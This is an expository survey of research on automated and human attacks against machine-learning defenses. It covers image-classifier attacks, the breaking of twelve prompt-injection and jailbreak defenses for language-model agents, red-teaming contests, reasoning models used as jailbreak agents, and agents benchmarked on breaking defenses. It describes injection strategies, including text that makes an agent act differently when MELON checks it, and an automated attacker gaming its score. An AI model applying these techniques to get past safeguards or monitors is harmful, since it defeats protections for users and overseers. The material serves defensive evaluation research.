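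Tramèr and colleagues write in their conclusion that AutoAttack only partially succeeded on two of the four defenses that they also attacked, while their own attacks broke both completely. This is true of k-Winners-Take-All. The other defense is presumably ME-Net, where their attack left between 13% and 15% accuracy and they doubted that anyone could lower it much further. On the version of ME-Net with adversarial training, AutoAttack lowered accuracy further than their attack did.

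Part of the gap on k-Winners-Take-All is due to computing time. Square Attack did best of AutoAttack's four components, leaving 20.4% accuracy. When Croce and Hein doubled its queries and gave it ten attempts instead of one, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. This longer run used at most 100,000 queries per image, compared with about two million evaluations for the hand-made attack.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether A³ could break k-Winners-Take-All without NES, the component an expert had used to break it. They removed NES from the library and ran the search again, and A³ found another attack that reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 2.3%.

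The detector called Turning a Weakness into a Strength seemed harder for A³ to break, since the hand-made attack used a line search that was not in the library. A³ instead chose PGD with a rather weak loss, which helped because the resulting images did not make the classifier suspiciously confident. AutoAttack had already lowered accuracy to 6.3% without taking the detector into account.

AutoAttack, a fixed suite, missed much of the weakness in a detector from outside the thirteen. It left 77.6% accuracy, whereas the adaptive attack built by the detector's designers, Stutz and colleagues, left 36.9%, or 31.6% when combined with attacks that use no gradients. A³ reached 39.5% with three attacks in sequence and 26.9% with eight. It mainly selected a loss that widens the gap between the top two probabilities, which is close to the objective that the designers had written by hand.

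In these cases an expert still usually finds the strongest attack, but the search finds one nearly as strong. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a defense works would reach the same conclusion from 2.3% as from 0.16%.

### Why search might be enough

The best argument for search is that adversarial examples are easy to check. Someone runs the original model on the altered image, sees whether the answer is wrong, and confirms that no pixel has changed too much. The check is the same whether the image came from expert analysis or the fiftieth random trial. A³ can try changes to the network that make no sense, such as removing a useful layer, because it tests every image on the original model. An expert uses insight to avoid wasting time on bad ideas, but a program can try many of them when each test is quick and reliable.

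Search has a chance because defenses tend to fail in familiar ways, which limits the number of attacks to try. Yao and colleagues counted nine different objectives across the thirteen hand-made breaks, a short list for a program to search. The reviewer who asked how many defenses needed a careful attack observed that most of the breaks came from EOT, BPDA or better settings for existing attacks. All of these can go into a library, so nobody has to rediscover them for the next defense.

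Automated attacks can also reduce the effect of a tester's bias. The first people to test a defense are usually its designers, who want it to work and can stop attacking when it appears to. Ensemble Diversity's own evaluation stopped PGD after ten steps. A poor evaluation need not reflect bad faith. Croce and Hein found that even designers who try to follow published guidelines can evaluate a defense poorly, and they blame the lack of a test that works without adjustment for each new defense. With AutoAttack, a designer can't choose too small a step or give up early.

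Designers can still run an automated attack badly. Yao and colleagues had to add BPDA to AutoAttack before comparing it with A³, because otherwise all its gradient-based attacks would have failed on defenses with a non-differentiable step. A designer who left BPDA out when testing such a defense would get an inflated robustness figure from a respected tool.

Modest computing needs may be the most practical reason to automate. Yao and colleagues ran the 24 searches at default settings on a single graphics card, using about eight days of computing. The shortest search took 40 minutes and the longest about 17 hours. AutoAttack, which needs no search, took between four minutes and 14 hours per model.

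Automated attacks take so little effort to run that researchers can test every new model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, had AutoAttack results for more than 120 models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared in 2022. Nobody has published hand-made attacks on that scale, though a leaderboard causes problems if designers start tailoring their defenses to its attack. Automation also helps when designers patch a broken defense, because a program can attack the new version overnight even if experts have lost interest.

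A search's speed matters less if an expert has to examine every result. So the case for replacement depends on how often a search misses something an expert would have found, and on whether anyone can tell when it has.

### What people put into the library

Much of the insight in A³ came from people. Yao and colleagues built its library by studying earlier adaptive attacks, including those on the thirteen defenses. They included score matching because researchers had discovered that it fools detectors, and layer removal because Tramèr and colleagues had broken a defense by deleting steps that only spoiled its gradients. A³ saves a good deal of labor by finding out which of these ideas works on a new model.

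Removing NES shows that the library has some redundancy, but not how A³ would do against a defense that nobody had thought of in 2021, because the people who chose the other parts already knew how k-Winners-Take-All and the detectors had failed. A fairer test would freeze the library first and then run the program on defenses published later.

A³ can also miss working attacks because of the order in which it searches. It picks its changes to the network by how much they help a cross-entropy attack, the same kind of attack that left Max-Mahalanobis with 89.5% accuracy. If a defense had both badly scaled scores and a step without gradients, repairing that step might not help the cross-entropy attack at all, and A³ could reject a repair that would have worked with a different loss. An expert who had read the code would know to fix both problems.

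When the right attack lies outside the library or takes longer than the time limit, A³ returns the best attack it found, so its results can overstate a defense's robustness. On a version of k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training and a perturbation limit of 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.9% accuracy and A³ left a similar 63.6%. When Yao and colleagues raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack, accuracy fell to 17.7%. The final attack took 38 hours to run, compared with under two hours for the one found at the default setting.

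Nothing in the default result showed that more time would help. An evaluator would need a reason to try it, such as knowing that this defense makes the network's output jump and that smoothing out the jumps takes a great many evaluations. More computing power solved this problem, but only after people decided to use it there. When an attack lacks the objective it needs, as in AutoAttack's long run against the dummy-class defense, extra time might achieve nothing.

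The tools' developers do not claim that search can fully replace hand-made attacks. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimal test. Yao and colleagues call their search space "inherently incomplete" and say that A³ automates part of the work of finding an adaptive attack, mainly the tedious trial and error. In 2021, they considered fully automated methods unable to invent truly new attacks.

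Experts are meant to add each new attack to A³'s library, where the program can combine it with everything else. In a test of whether a growing library would slow the search, eight random attacks and four dummy losses made the search space four times as large. A³ needed only one and a half times as long to find attacks of the same strength. An expert can therefore add a new idea without first proving that it will be useful, and the program will test it on every new defense.

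## The case for automated attacks plus human attackers

Carlini and Tramèr concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but they later helped automate some. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including both of them, used programs to attack twelve defenses for language models and broke all twelve, fully or substantially. The group still doesn't think programs are enough, and calls automated evaluation "effective but not robust". No one should trust a defense that fails automated evaluation, but passing it proves little, because a person may still break the defense.

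Most of the twelve defenses are meant to stop prompt injection. Suppose an assistant reads a user's calendar, and an attacker has sent an invitation whose text tells the assistant to email a stranger. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the email. The other defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe most successful attacks on prompts as a four-step loop. The attacker *proposes* candidate texts, *scores* them by trying them on the defended system, *selects* the most promising, and *updates* how it produces candidates before starting again. The team ran this loop in four forms.

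The gradient form adapts PGD to text. A word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel can, so the attack computes a gradient for the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, then swaps in real words that lie roughly in the direction the gradient indicates. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable and used GCG on only one defense.

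The reinforcement-learning method takes a language model with no safety training and trains it to write attacks that score well. The model gets five attempts per session and 32 sessions on each task. Against one defense, it failed almost completely at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

The search-based attack is a genetic algorithm. It sorts earlier attempts into cells by length and diversity and keeps only the best one in each cell. It then gives the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a sample of attempts, with their scores and the target's responses, and asks for better versions. A second language model rates each new attempt from 1 to 10. Recording only success or failure would work badly, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt would get the same score.

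Human attackers follow the same loop when they try a text, watch what happens and edit it. Nasr and colleagues held a public contest for this form of attack.

### The twelve defenses

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table compares the adaptive attacks with the fixed or weaker attacks for which Nasr and colleagues report a success rate.

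| Type | Defense | What it does | Fixed or weaker attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreak attempts | – | 100% |
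| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on injected instructions | – | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classifier trained on known attacks | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Classifier trained on known attacks | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Classifier trained on known attacks | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 28% | 90% |
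| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Near zero | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the filters and MELON come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The fixed attack is a single template from the benchmark. The adaptive attack is the genetic search, which typically needed 14 to 46 queries for its first success on a task. MetaSecAlign is itself a fine-tuned model, and language-model agents have since attacked it too.

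The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, while the search succeeded on 75% of tasks. A designer who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the template would wrongly report perfect security.

PIGuard did provide some protection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded on every task when there was no defense, and PIGuard stopped it on 29% of them. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues think filters of this kind are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, although they doubt that the small gain in robustness would survive if the filters were tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

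Nasr and colleagues also deliberately left out systems, such as CaMeL, that make the agent decide on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have failed on most of the chosen tasks. They object that this design suits only some tasks and makes the agent noticeably less useful. Still, the twelve breaks don't show whether such systems work on the tasks they suit.

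### What knowledge of the defense adds

MELON is one of the few papers to measure how much an automated attacker gains from knowing its target. Its defense runs the agent on the user's real request and records the agent's actions, such as sending an email. It then runs the agent again on the same data, but replaces the request with a neutral one to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the data rather than the user, and the defense raises an alarm.

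An attack therefore has to work in the real run but not in the summary run. With no information about MELON, the search found texts that did this by chance, and it succeeded on 76% of tasks with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model. The researchers then gave the program full details of MELON's paper and implementation. The language model that proposes new attempts soon wrote injections telling the agent to ignore the hidden instruction if its task was to summarize, and success rose to 95%.

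The condition is the kind of defense-specific insight that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could supply, and here a language model produced it after reading a description of the defense. But the description gives a strong hint, because anyone who knows that the second run always asks for a summary can guess that an attack should behave differently during summaries. Many of the image defenses, by contrast, had weaknesses that their designers' papers did not describe.

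People also supplied knowledge by writing the scores. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as hostile if the model fails to repeat the key. An attack must redirect the main model and still let the second model repeat the key. The researchers gave the reinforcement-learning attacker a score that combined how unlikely the main model was to produce the attacker's desired output with 1.5 times how unlikely the second model was to produce the key. They also gave it the methods section of the defense's paper. The attacker redirected the main model in every case, but a person had already turned the defense into an objective, which was often the hard step in attacking image detectors.

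### People and search on the same tasks

The contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as they happened, and learned whether the attack had worked. The organizers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defense might be present. A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus its token count. The shortest successful injection on each challenge won $200, and the overall winner received $8,000.

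The contest and the search both produced results on 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defense. Contest participants, taken together, broke all 29. The search broke 20 of them (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The human figure counts all participants as one attacker. If $n$ people attack a scenario independently and each has a probability $p$ of breaking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

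$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A crowd of attackers can succeed nearly every time even if most of its members fail. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. The automated search ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues say its results vary a lot from run to run, so they expect that several independent runs would improve them significantly.

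Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Three is too small a sample to rank people against programs, and participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

The pooled result proves that all 29 scenarios were breakable, so the search's failure to break nine of them was false reassurance. An evaluator who had only the search would not have known this. Participants also broke the scenarios with less information in some respects, since the search received a filter's confidence score after each attempt and they did not.

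The success rate of individual attempts is a poor measure of a defense's strength. Participants' attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 28.8% of the time without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but the difference may also reflect who was attacking and what they had already learned. The scoring encouraged people who had found a working attack to keep submitting shorter versions, and an evaluator can learn little from those submissions about how hard the first success was.

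The human attackers in the contest did not change the conclusion about any of the twelve defenses, because an automated attack had been enough to discredit each one. They made a difference on particular combinations of model and task. This matters most to a developer who wants to know whether a specific product is safe, and it matters more when the underlying model is harder to attack. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, for example, the automated search succeeded on only 47% of tasks.

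### Why people do better on text than on images

PGD beats people at attacking image classifiers because many small steps along the gradient add up. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers then treated language models as the same problem, but their automated attacks were slow, expensive and hard to tune. Human experts routinely did better through creative trial and error.

Prompts are hard to search because there are an enormous number of them and text can't be changed in small steps. Changing one word can alter a model's behavior a lot or not at all. Progress is also hard to measure. While designing the genetic search, the researchers found that the probability a model gives to the desired output was not a useful score, so they had to rely on written feedback and a second model's rating.

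Human attackers understand the text they are working with. One common trick presents the malicious action as something the agent must do before it can complete the user's request. Prompt Sandwiching fails against this trick because repeating the user's request only gives the agent more reason to take the malicious action. A person can see this after reading one sentence about the defense, but a program that swaps tokens has to find the trick by trial and error.

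This explains the failure of gradient attacks better than it explains any lasting limit on automation. The language model inside the genetic search can also write a plausible precondition, which is probably why the search often takes a few dozen queries while GCG takes hundreds of thousands. Nasr and colleagues limit their claim to the present, saying that people are often the more successful attackers "at this moment in time".

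### Newer contests and model attackers

Crowds of human attackers no longer succeed every time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a late-2025 contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. Participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took that action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

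Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 scenarios in the main contest, but broke Claude Opus 4.5 on only 13, despite about 12,000 attempts. The other 24 scenarios may be breakable too, because a failed human attack doesn't prove robustness any more than a failed search does. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, which suggests the attackers had not run out of working methods. The totals don't show whether later successes came on scenarios nobody had broken before.

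A few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios. One person contributed all 63 attacks in the largest group, which framed the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This helps explain why a pooled result can be much better than a typical participant's. It also means that a contest without such people could make a model look safe.

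Once a person has found an attack like this, a program can replay it on every new model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Replaying old attacks can therefore expose a weak model with little effort, but it is a much weaker test of a model stronger than the ones the attacks were found on.

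Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested attackers that need no human involvement once they start. They instructed four reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering) to jailbreak nine target models in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. The reported success rate of 97.14% is also pooled. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm rating.

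Results varied widely by attacker and target. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on 12.86%, largely because it tended to reveal its plans to the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave an answer with the highest harm rating to 90% of the requests for at least one attacker. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 2.86%, or two requests out of 70, so the 97% figure greatly overstates the chance of breaking that model.

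Hagendorff and colleagues also ran a control with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker. Only four of 900 target responses received the highest harm rating. They conclude that reasoning is essential to this kind of attack, although a single comparison model is weak evidence. The results show that a model can carry out a long persuasive conversation in place of a human. They provide less evidence that it can devise its own strategy, because the researchers had refined the attackers' instruction through extensive testing, and the attackers mostly used the kinds of persuasion listed in that instruction.

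They also tested a defense that adds a fixed safety reminder to every message sent to the target. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages led to an answer with the highest harm rating. But they describe no attempt to adapt the attacker to the reminder, so the result is open to the objection Nasr and colleagues raised against the original tests of the twelve defenses.

Automated attacks have improved in 2026. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) developed IHO, an attack that needs only query access to its target. They report that, without being adapted to the defense, IHO succeeded considerably more often than earlier methods against layered defenses, such as a model trained with Circuit Breakers plus a separate detector. But we can't tell from an improvement over earlier programs how far programs still are from the best human attackers. Neither the contest that Dziemian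 and colleagues describe nor the study of reasoning models gave people and programs the same tasks.

Developers use both in the meantime. Gray Swan, whose platform hosted that contest, has a trained attacker called Shade. Dziemian and colleagues say developers have used it to evaluate frontier models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Shade alongside the human contest, which Gray Swan repeated several times up to August 2026. Reflection, which developed Beam, is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for people who can break agents in the software that customers use.

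### Automated graders

To check an attack on an image classifier, a program only has to compare the model's answer with the correct label. Jailbreaks are harder to check because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and researchers with thousands of answers usually have another language model do this. Since that model can be wrong, this weakens one of the best arguments for automated search, which is that a program can try many bad attacks as long as it can reliably detect a good one.

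An attacker that optimizes a score can raise it by exploiting flaws in how it is computed. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, where the goal was to make the model output a particular phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised its score but was weak evidence about the defense. Scores from safety classifiers can be exploited too, because the classifiers are machine-learning models that adversarial examples can fool. The researchers therefore checked every reported attack by hand.

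Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the agent's record for the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model then rated how well the agent's final answer hid the attack, with a pass mark of 7 out of 10. They based the pass mark on experience from earlier contests and did not test it on these data.

The second judgment considerably lowers the reported success rates for both models. Attacks made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the language model's check, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter passed. A user whose files an agent has deleted might reasonably want to know how often the agent takes the harmful action, whether or not it passes the check.

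Even several graders can leave doubt about individual cases. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) report in the preprint of their jailbreak study that their three model judges ranked answers in a similar order, but that the judges' average Cohen's kappa was only 0.52, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study's success rates depend on the highest rating, so it matters whether the judges agree on where that rating begins.

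Contest organizers have had people decide disputed cases. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes failed, even though it is based on actions rather than opinions, and had human judges decide appeals. In an earlier contest with 22 models, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), automated systems made the first judgment and experts from the UK AI Security Institute handled appeals. A participant who believes the grader is wrong has a reason to appeal, but an automated attacker records the score and moves on to the next attempt.

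## Whether agents can break a defense from its code

Breaking a defense takes an idea and a program that carries it out. For most hand-made attacks, the same experts supplied both. But in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) supplied the ideas for attacking a defense called AI-Guardian, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, wrote the code.

### A person's ideas and a model's code

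AI-Guardian appeared at a leading computer-security conference in 2023, and it depends on a secret. Its designers train a classifier $f$ to respond to a hidden trigger, which overwrites some pixels of an image with a fixed pattern:

$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1 - M)\cdot Z$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for each pixel that the trigger leaves alone and 0 for each pixel that it overwrites, and $Z$ holds the pattern. Without the trigger, $f$ labels a picture of a 3 as a 3. With the trigger, it answers according to a secret reshuffling $P$ of the classes, so every 3 might come out as a 7. The defended system adds the trigger to each image and then reverses the reshuffling:

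$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big)$$

Changes that fool $f$ alone are not supposed to fool $g$. The attacker can see $f$ and its gradients and can query $g$ for its scores, but doesn't know $M$, $Z$ or $P$.

Carlini's attack recovers these secrets one at a time. For handwritten digits, which are 28 pixels wide and 28 high, it works as follows:

1. To find the mask, query $g$ on a black image and then on 784 images that each have one pixel lit. If lighting a pixel leaves the scores exactly the same, the trigger overwrites that pixel.
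2. To find the reshuffling, run PGD on $f$ for only ten steps, looking for a single change that turns many images of one class into another. Training has taught $f$ to answer 7 when a 3 carries the trigger, so 7 is the easiest wrong answer to reach from 3. This step needs no queries to $g$.
3. To find the pattern, start from a guess and adjust it by gradient descent until a copy of the system gives the same scores as the real one. The attack needs only 78 images for this and can reuse ones it has already queried.

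An attacker who has all three secrets can treat $g$ like any other white-box model. Carlini tested each step on 100 models he had trained, and the recovery was perfect every time. He then attacked the designers' models, allowing each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its range. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, and in 92% of cases it produced the specific wrong answer he had chosen. The designers had claimed 98% robustness, and they acknowledged that the attack works.

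Carlini published his whole conversation with GPT-4, including the false starts. Some attacks failed because the idea was bad, even though the code ran correctly. For example, he asked for an attack that recovers the pattern before he realized he needed the reshuffling first. When an instruction was unclear, GPT-4 wrote code that did something else instead of asking, and it repeated mistakes he had already corrected. He fixed some simple bugs by hand and was sure he could have written the attack faster himself.

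He had also chosen the target because he noticed, before GPT-4 wrote any code, that the published results looked impossible. The designers reported that their attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when each pixel could change by twice its full range. At that limit an attacker can replace the image with any other image, so the attacks must have been faulty.

The AI-Guardian attack therefore shows that a 2023 model could implement an expert's plan, but not that it could have found the plan itself. Carlini also says that breaking this defense needed no new ideas.

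### What AutoAdvExBench asks of an agent

AutoAdvExBench tests whether agents can break defenses without an expert. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers posted over ten years and used simple filters and a language model to narrow them to 1,652 possible defenses. From these, they picked by hand 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most still did not run after a few hours of manual effort, usually because the code needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The researchers got defenses from 46 papers working, which gave them 51 implementations because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses have more than one version.

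The benchmark also includes 24 defenses from a self-study course that Google published in 2020. These are published defenses rewritten to be as short and easy to analyze as possible. Carlini and colleagues compare them to capture-the-flag challenges, the puzzles that security professionals use for training.

For each defense, an agent can receive the paper, the source code, a correct implementation of the classification step, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It has to return an altered version of each image that stays within the limit. The limit is 8/255 of the full pixel range for CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs in ImageNet, and 0.3 for handwritten digits. The agent may use any method and unlimited computing time. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

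The agents attack without help on any particular defense, but they needed people to supply the overall plan. When the researchers gave three models the paper and code and asked for an attack in one go, none of the models broke a defense, even in eight attempts. When the models could run their code and fix errors for 30 rounds, they broke only three defenses. Agent software built for general programming tasks did little better. The researchers therefore wrote their sequence of four tasks, which follows the order in which a human attacker would work.

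### The gap between teaching code and real code

The conference version of the paper, from July 2025, has the strongest results. Carlini and colleagues report these success rates:

| Attacker | Teaching versions | Real implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |

The two Claude models are almost equal on the teaching versions, but the newer one breaks more than twice as many real defenses. Testing them only on the teaching versions would have missed most of this improvement.

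Agents' much better results on the teaching versions suggest that they don't fail on real defenses mainly because they can't work out how a defense goes wrong. The teaching versions implement real ideas from the literature, so an attacker has to see much the same thing in both sets. If seeing it were the main difficulty, simpler code shouldn't help so much. Carlini and colleagues take the gap as a measure of how much harder real systems are to attack than educational exercises.

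Part of the gap probably comes from how the defenses were selected. The two sets don't contain matched pairs of the same defenses, and people who write a course choose exercises that students can solve. The researchers collected the real defenses without knowing whether anybody could break them, and some may be as robust as their designers claim.

### Where an agent gets stuck

The first version of the paper follows each agent through the four tasks. Its best agent on real defenses was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broke 11 of the 51. Carlini and colleagues give the following counts for it, from which the losses follow by subtraction:

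| Task | Defenses completed | Lost here | Usual reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defense in a form suited to attack | 31 | 20 | Image processing written in ordinary Python |
| Make it differentiable | 22 | 9 | A step with no obvious smooth replacement |
| Take one useful gradient step | 13 | 9 | A gradient that points nowhere useful |
| Iterate with PGD | 11 | 2 | Gradient masking that the agent didn't repair |

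In half of the 40 failures, the agent didn't manage to rewrite the defense as a function it could attack. The defense already worked on the researchers' machine, and the function only had to take an image as a tensor (an array that a machine-learning library can differentiate through) and return class probabilities. But many defenses alter the image with ordinary Python code, which is tedious to translate.

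Another 11 failures, just over a quarter, came after the agent had obtained a gradient. According to Carlini and colleagues, the one-step attack failed only where the gradient gave no useful direction for finding adversarial examples. In one case the agent had written its own substitute gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which did not resemble the step it replaced as a good BPDA substitute would. The agent never found the right fix when a defense masked its gradients in a way that defeated PGD.

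The remaining nine failures are harder to classify because making a defense differentiable requires both writing code and deciding what can replace the non-differentiable step. If these nine count as coding problems, such problems account for 29 of the 40 failures.

Some failures in the first task happened because the agent misunderstood its results. A few defenses behave randomly, so two correct versions give slightly different outputs on the same image. The agent sometimes wrote a correct version, saw that its output didn't exactly match the original's, and concluded that it had made a mistake.

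The count of useless gradients may be too high as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered the accuracy of one defense, which combines pre-training with adversarial training, from 88.7% to 61.1%, and this attack counts as a failure. But an attack that fools the model on more than a quarter of the images has probably found a useful gradient, and the defense may be fairly robust. Carlini and colleagues call the judgments about intermediate tasks subjective, and only the final count is objective.

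### Was insight the bottleneck?

The agents of early 2025 mostly could not break a defense from its code. The stage counts suggest this, and so does a small experiment that the researchers ran to check for contamination. Experts had already published attacks on some of these defenses, so the researchers gave the agent the relevant attack paper. The paper states the insight plainly, but an agent that can't yet run the defense can't use it, and the success rate did not rise significantly.

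More deliberation did not help either. OpenAI's reasoning models generally did worse than non-reasoning Claude models. The researchers also had the reasoning model o3-mini review Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work after every five actions and offer advice, but the combination did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. They suspect that reasoning models need differently designed agent software, so these results may reflect the setup more than the value of deliberation.

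The older GPT-4 wrote code to attack AI-Guardian without much trouble, but it had an easier job. It first wrote its own small version of the defense from Carlini's description and attacked that. When the designers' source code arrived and GPT-4 had to convert their trained models from one machine-learning library to another, it made several errors with array shapes. Models could already write new code to a clear specification easily in 2023, but they still struggled with other people's research code two years later.

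Insight may still matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obtained gradients for 22 defenses and broke 11 of them, apparently those where a standard attack works once the code runs correctly. The agent did not recover when the gradients were misleading. If better models overcome the coding problems, defenses with misleading gradients will become the main obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues had these cases in mind when they argued that attacks need a human designer.

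Three of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand allow a rough comparison. Each figure is the defended model's accuracy under attack, and the networks sometimes differ.

| Defense | Best agent | Automated search or suite | Hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 36.4% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis | No measured attack | 0% | Below 0.5% |

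On k-Winners-Take-All, the best agent did about as well as the search program A³. On the other two defenses, older and simpler tools did much better than the agents, and no agent produced an attack on Max-Mahalanobis that the researchers could score.

But someone has to get a defense running before A³ or AutoAttack can start, and the agent failed most often at this step. Once the defense runs, a search program can try dozens of losses and repairs, whereas the agent gave up when it met bad gradients. An agent that prepared the code and then called a search program might therefore break defenses that neither can break alone, and it would need no more insight than A³'s library already contains.

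### How much the 37% can bear

The 37% figure is specific to the benchmark's defenses and pass mark. Several features of the benchmark lead the figure to underestimate what agents could do on a new defense, and others lead it to overestimate this.

Old software lowers the success rate. Sixteen of the 51 implementations use TensorFlow 1, the first version of a machine-learning library that has since changed completely. None of the models in the first version of the paper broke any of these 16. They kept calling functions that don't exist in TensorFlow 1 and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Excluding the 16 would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 21% (11 of 51) to 31% (11 of 35). This problem will rarely affect tests of defenses published this year.

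Effective defenses also lower the agents' success rate, because no attacker could meet the pass mark on them. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. The benchmark includes several later refinements of adversarial training that aim to be more robust than that network. The best agent reduced their accuracy only to between roughly 57% and 67%, and even a perfect attack might not halve their clean accuracy.

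Nobody knows how many of the 51 defenses are out of reach in this way. If ten were, the ensemble's 37% success rate on all the defenses would be about 46% on the breakable ones, still well below the 87% on the teaching versions.

The pass mark also counts some large drops in accuracy as failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut one implementation's accuracy from 85.3% to 48.3%, which would discredit most published claims of robustness. Conversely, an attack that leaves 40% accuracy can count as a success, although an expert would keep going. The successes were usually decisive, however. The agents in the first version of the paper broke 14 real defenses between them, and for ten of these the best attack left less than 7% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues still warn against treating any one success as a definitive break, because they may have simplified a defense or chosen poor settings for it.

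Contamination could inflate the figure, since a model may have read a published attack during training. The researchers considered this a minor problem because success rates were low and giving the agent the attack papers didn't help. That argument applies only to weak agents. A model that can run the code and follow a paper could break an old defense by repeating what an expert did, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. The benchmark's own results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, worsens the problem for future models by publishing logs of the agents' attempts.

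*Auto-ART* (2026) proposes a replacement benchmark that would address part of this problem. It would use real defense code from repositories created after a model's training ended, and include unique strings in the benchmark files so that researchers can check whether a model has trained on them. It would also grade tasks by the kind of code, from attacks on a single function to attacks that require understanding how a whole project is built. This would separate difficulty with code from difficulty with the ideas behind an attack more clearly than AutoAdvExBench does.

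### What an attempt costs

The agents cost little to run, even when they failed. In the first version of the benchmark paper, model fees ranged from $0.51 per defense for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for o1, so running an agent on all 75 defenses would cost about $38 to $280. The researchers report a running time of 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one modest graphics card.

A successful break costs more. The most expensive model, o1, broke only three of the 51 real defenses, at about $64 per break. That is still less than an expert's time would usually cost, since Carlini estimated in 2023 that breaking a published defense typically takes a few hours.

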